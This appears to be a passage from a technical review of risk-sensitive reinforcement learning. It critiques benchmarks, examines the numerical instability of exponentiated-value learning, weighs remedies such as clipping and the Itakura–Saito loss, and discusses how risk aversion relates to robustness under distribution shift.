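Risk aversion doesn't affect the optimal policy in the special growth case, although the case is meant to test strong risk aversion, with θ = 45 and θ = 180 (converted from the paper's σ, which is θ/γ in this model). The value function is linear in the logarithm of capital and in a normally distributed shock, so the entropic adjustment subtracts the same constant whatever the agent does. At every θ, the agent saves a fixed share of output, equal to the capital share times the discount factor. The policy network only has to learn this constant share, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the method finds the right policy when risk aversion affects the choice.

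The linear-control benchmark has a problem with its sign. The agent minimises costs, and the printed recursion replaces the next cost V with

−(2/σ) ln E[exp(−σV/2)]

This is below the mean cost, so the agent treats risk as a benefit. With σ = 1, it is risk-seeking.

Reversing the sign would change the problem completely. In the published eight-state example, each of the four controls moves two states by almost the same amount, so the agent has little influence on the difference between them. As an approximation, take a single state that the agent can't control, which persists from one step to the next and has shocks with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the lifetime cost is P times the square of the state, plus a constant, then at the paper's discount factor of 0.96

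| Attitude to risk | Equation for P | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (as printed) | P = 1 + 0.96P/(1 + 0.01P) | 8.6 |
| Risk-neutral | P = 1 + 0.96P | 25 |
| Risk-averse | P = 1 + 0.96P/(1 − 0.01P) | none |

A risk-averse agent with the same σ would probably face an infinite cost. The benchmark shows that the networks can handle many dimensions, but it doesn't test them on a problem with similarly strong risk aversion.

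Peng and Guo call CEL the first deep learning algorithm for high-dimensional problems with recursive utility. They also cite a 2023 climate model by Friedl and co-authors that has Epstein–Zin preferences and 12 state variables. The method used to solve that model computes the certainty equivalent by numerical integration over three shocks, which becomes impractical with many more shocks.

### Overflow and vanishing gradients

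When the model is unknown, the natural approach is to train a network on exponentiated values, because single transitions give unbiased targets for them. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, show how this goes wrong. They work with tasks of finite length without discounting, so the static and recursive objectives agree. (Their β is −θ.)

The experiment uses CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. It compares ordinary deep Q-learning with a network trained to predict exp(−θQ) at θ = 1, 0.1, −0.1 and −1, over 200,000 steps. The network's predictions and gradients shrink to almost zero when θ is positive, and become orders of magnitude larger than in ordinary deep Q-learning when θ is negative. The network learns an optimal policy at only one of the four values of θ.

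The cause is numerical. CartPole's transitions are deterministic, so the agent's attitude to risk shouldn't change the best policy. But neural networks usually use single-precision numbers, which overflow above about e^88 and round to zero below about e^(−103). At |θ| = 1, the exponential of the return falls outside that range once the pole has stayed up for a little over 100 steps.

Other researchers have had better results on CartPole. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) report in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* that earlier policy-gradient and actor-critic methods with exponential objectives outperformed risk-neutral versions, and that the actor-critic did so even when the pole length changed between training and testing. When nothing changes between training and testing, a gain on a deterministic task presumably comes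 from how the loss affects learning rather than from better handling of risk.

Granados and Pacheco stabilise training by having the network output the exponent instead of the exponentiated value. If x is the predicted exponent and y the target, the gradient of the squared error contains the factor e^x(e^x − e^y), which they rewrite as

e^(x + max(x,y)) × f(x,y)

where f always lies between −1 and 1. They then subtract a constant from the exponent of the first factor and clip the result. With these changes, the network learns an optimal policy at all four settings.

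(The printed targets use the maximum over next actions. For a risk-averse agent, a high exponentiated value is bad, so the correct choice is the minimum, as in the update of Thoppe and colleagues. The code may differ from the formula.)

Their full algorithm, rsEAC, adds a network that chooses actions. They report that it reliably learns risk-sensitive policies with high returns in risky versions of MuJoCo's simulated robot tasks. The proof that its policy updates improve the agent covers only policies stored in a table, because the updates leave out a hard-to-estimate term of the gradient.

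### What the remedies cost

QuantEcon's value iteration uses the "log-sum-exp" shift, which subtracts the largest exponent to avoid overflow. The shift is exact when the probabilities are known. It also prevents overflow with a batch of sampled next states, but it does not remove the bias from taking the logarithm of a sample average.

Having a network output the exponent adds no bias either, if the network is flexible enough to fit every state. A less flexible network can't fit them all, and the squared error then gives most of the weight to the states with the largest exponentiated values. At θ = 1, a state whose value is 10 lower than another's gets about e^20, or 485 million, times as much weight. Subtracting a common constant prevents overflow but leaves these ratios unchanged.

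Clipping lets the other states count, but for a risk-averse agent the largest terms are the bad outcomes, so clipping makes it less risk-averse. The safe-or-risky problem from the earlier sections shows how strong this effect can be. At γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, each fall into the trap gives an exponentiated sample of about 19,700. Suppose the learner caps each sample:

| Cap on each sample | Learned value of the risky action | Choice |
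|---|---|---|
| none | −47.59 | safe |
| 1,000 | −21.5 | safe |
| 100 | −5.7 | safe |
| 10 | 0.13 | risky |

Granados and Pacheco clip gradients instead of samples, so these figures don't apply directly to their method, but the bias is in the same direction. Experiments on CartPole can't detect this bias because the optimal policy there doesn't depend on θ.

Another remedy is to change the loss. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) points out that ordinary squared error doesn't learn the correct entropic value, and that squared error on exponentiated values becomes unstable when values are large. It proposes a loss based on the Itakura–Saito divergence, which for positive numbers p and q is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. With p as the exponentiated target and q as the exponentiated estimate, this becomes

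exp(−θz) + θz − 1

where z is the target minus the estimate. It is θ times the loss that Su, Hau and colleagues use for total-reward Q-learning.

This loss depends only on the difference between target and estimate, so adding a constant to all values doesn't change it. The table shows the size of the gradient at θ = 0.1 when the estimate is 10 too high, with squared errors halved as usual:

| Loss | Value it learns | Estimate 0 | Estimate 1,000 | Estimate −1,000 |
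|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squared error on exponentiated values | entropic | 0.17 | 2 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 1 × 10⁸⁶ |
| Itakura–Saito | entropic | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The Itakura–Saito loss introduces no bias, but large negative surprises still produce very large gradients. At θ = 0.1, for example, a surprise of −100 gives a gradient of about 2,200. A learner may have to limit such steps, which brings back the bias towards risk neutrality.

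### Robustness when conditions change

Enders and colleagues are mainly interested in risk aversion as protection against changed conditions. They modify soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to value them, and that rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. They start from the static entropic objective and derive an equation that allows learning from single transitions. (Their β is −θ/γ in the resulting recursion.)

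The derivation replaces E[X^γ] with (E[X])^γ on the grounds that γ is close to 1. This turns the static objective into the recursive one, so the equation is exact for the recursive objective rather than the intended static one. The difference can matter even at γ = 0.99, because the static agent's risk aversion halves after 69 steps while the recursive agent's stays constant. Another approximation, for θ close to 0, replaces E[exp(−θX)] with exp(−θE[X]). Taken literally, this would remove risk aversion, so the theory is reliable only when risk aversion is weak.

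They test the algorithm in a grid world of their own design, which represents problems such as inventory control and vehicle dispatch. The risk-averse version performs better than risk-neutral soft actor-critic when conditions differ from those in training, and no worse when they are the same. This fits the link with robust control, in which an entropic agent plans for altered transition probabilities.

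Two simpler approaches also improved robustness. Training on altered data worked well, but Enders and colleagues consider it less widely applicable. A stronger reward for randomness did better than risk aversion under changed conditions but worse under the training conditions. Risk aversion has the better weighted average when the training conditions get more than 37 percent of the weight. The two methods tie at 37 percent, so the gain from extra randomness under changed conditions is about 59 percent as large as the loss under the training conditions.
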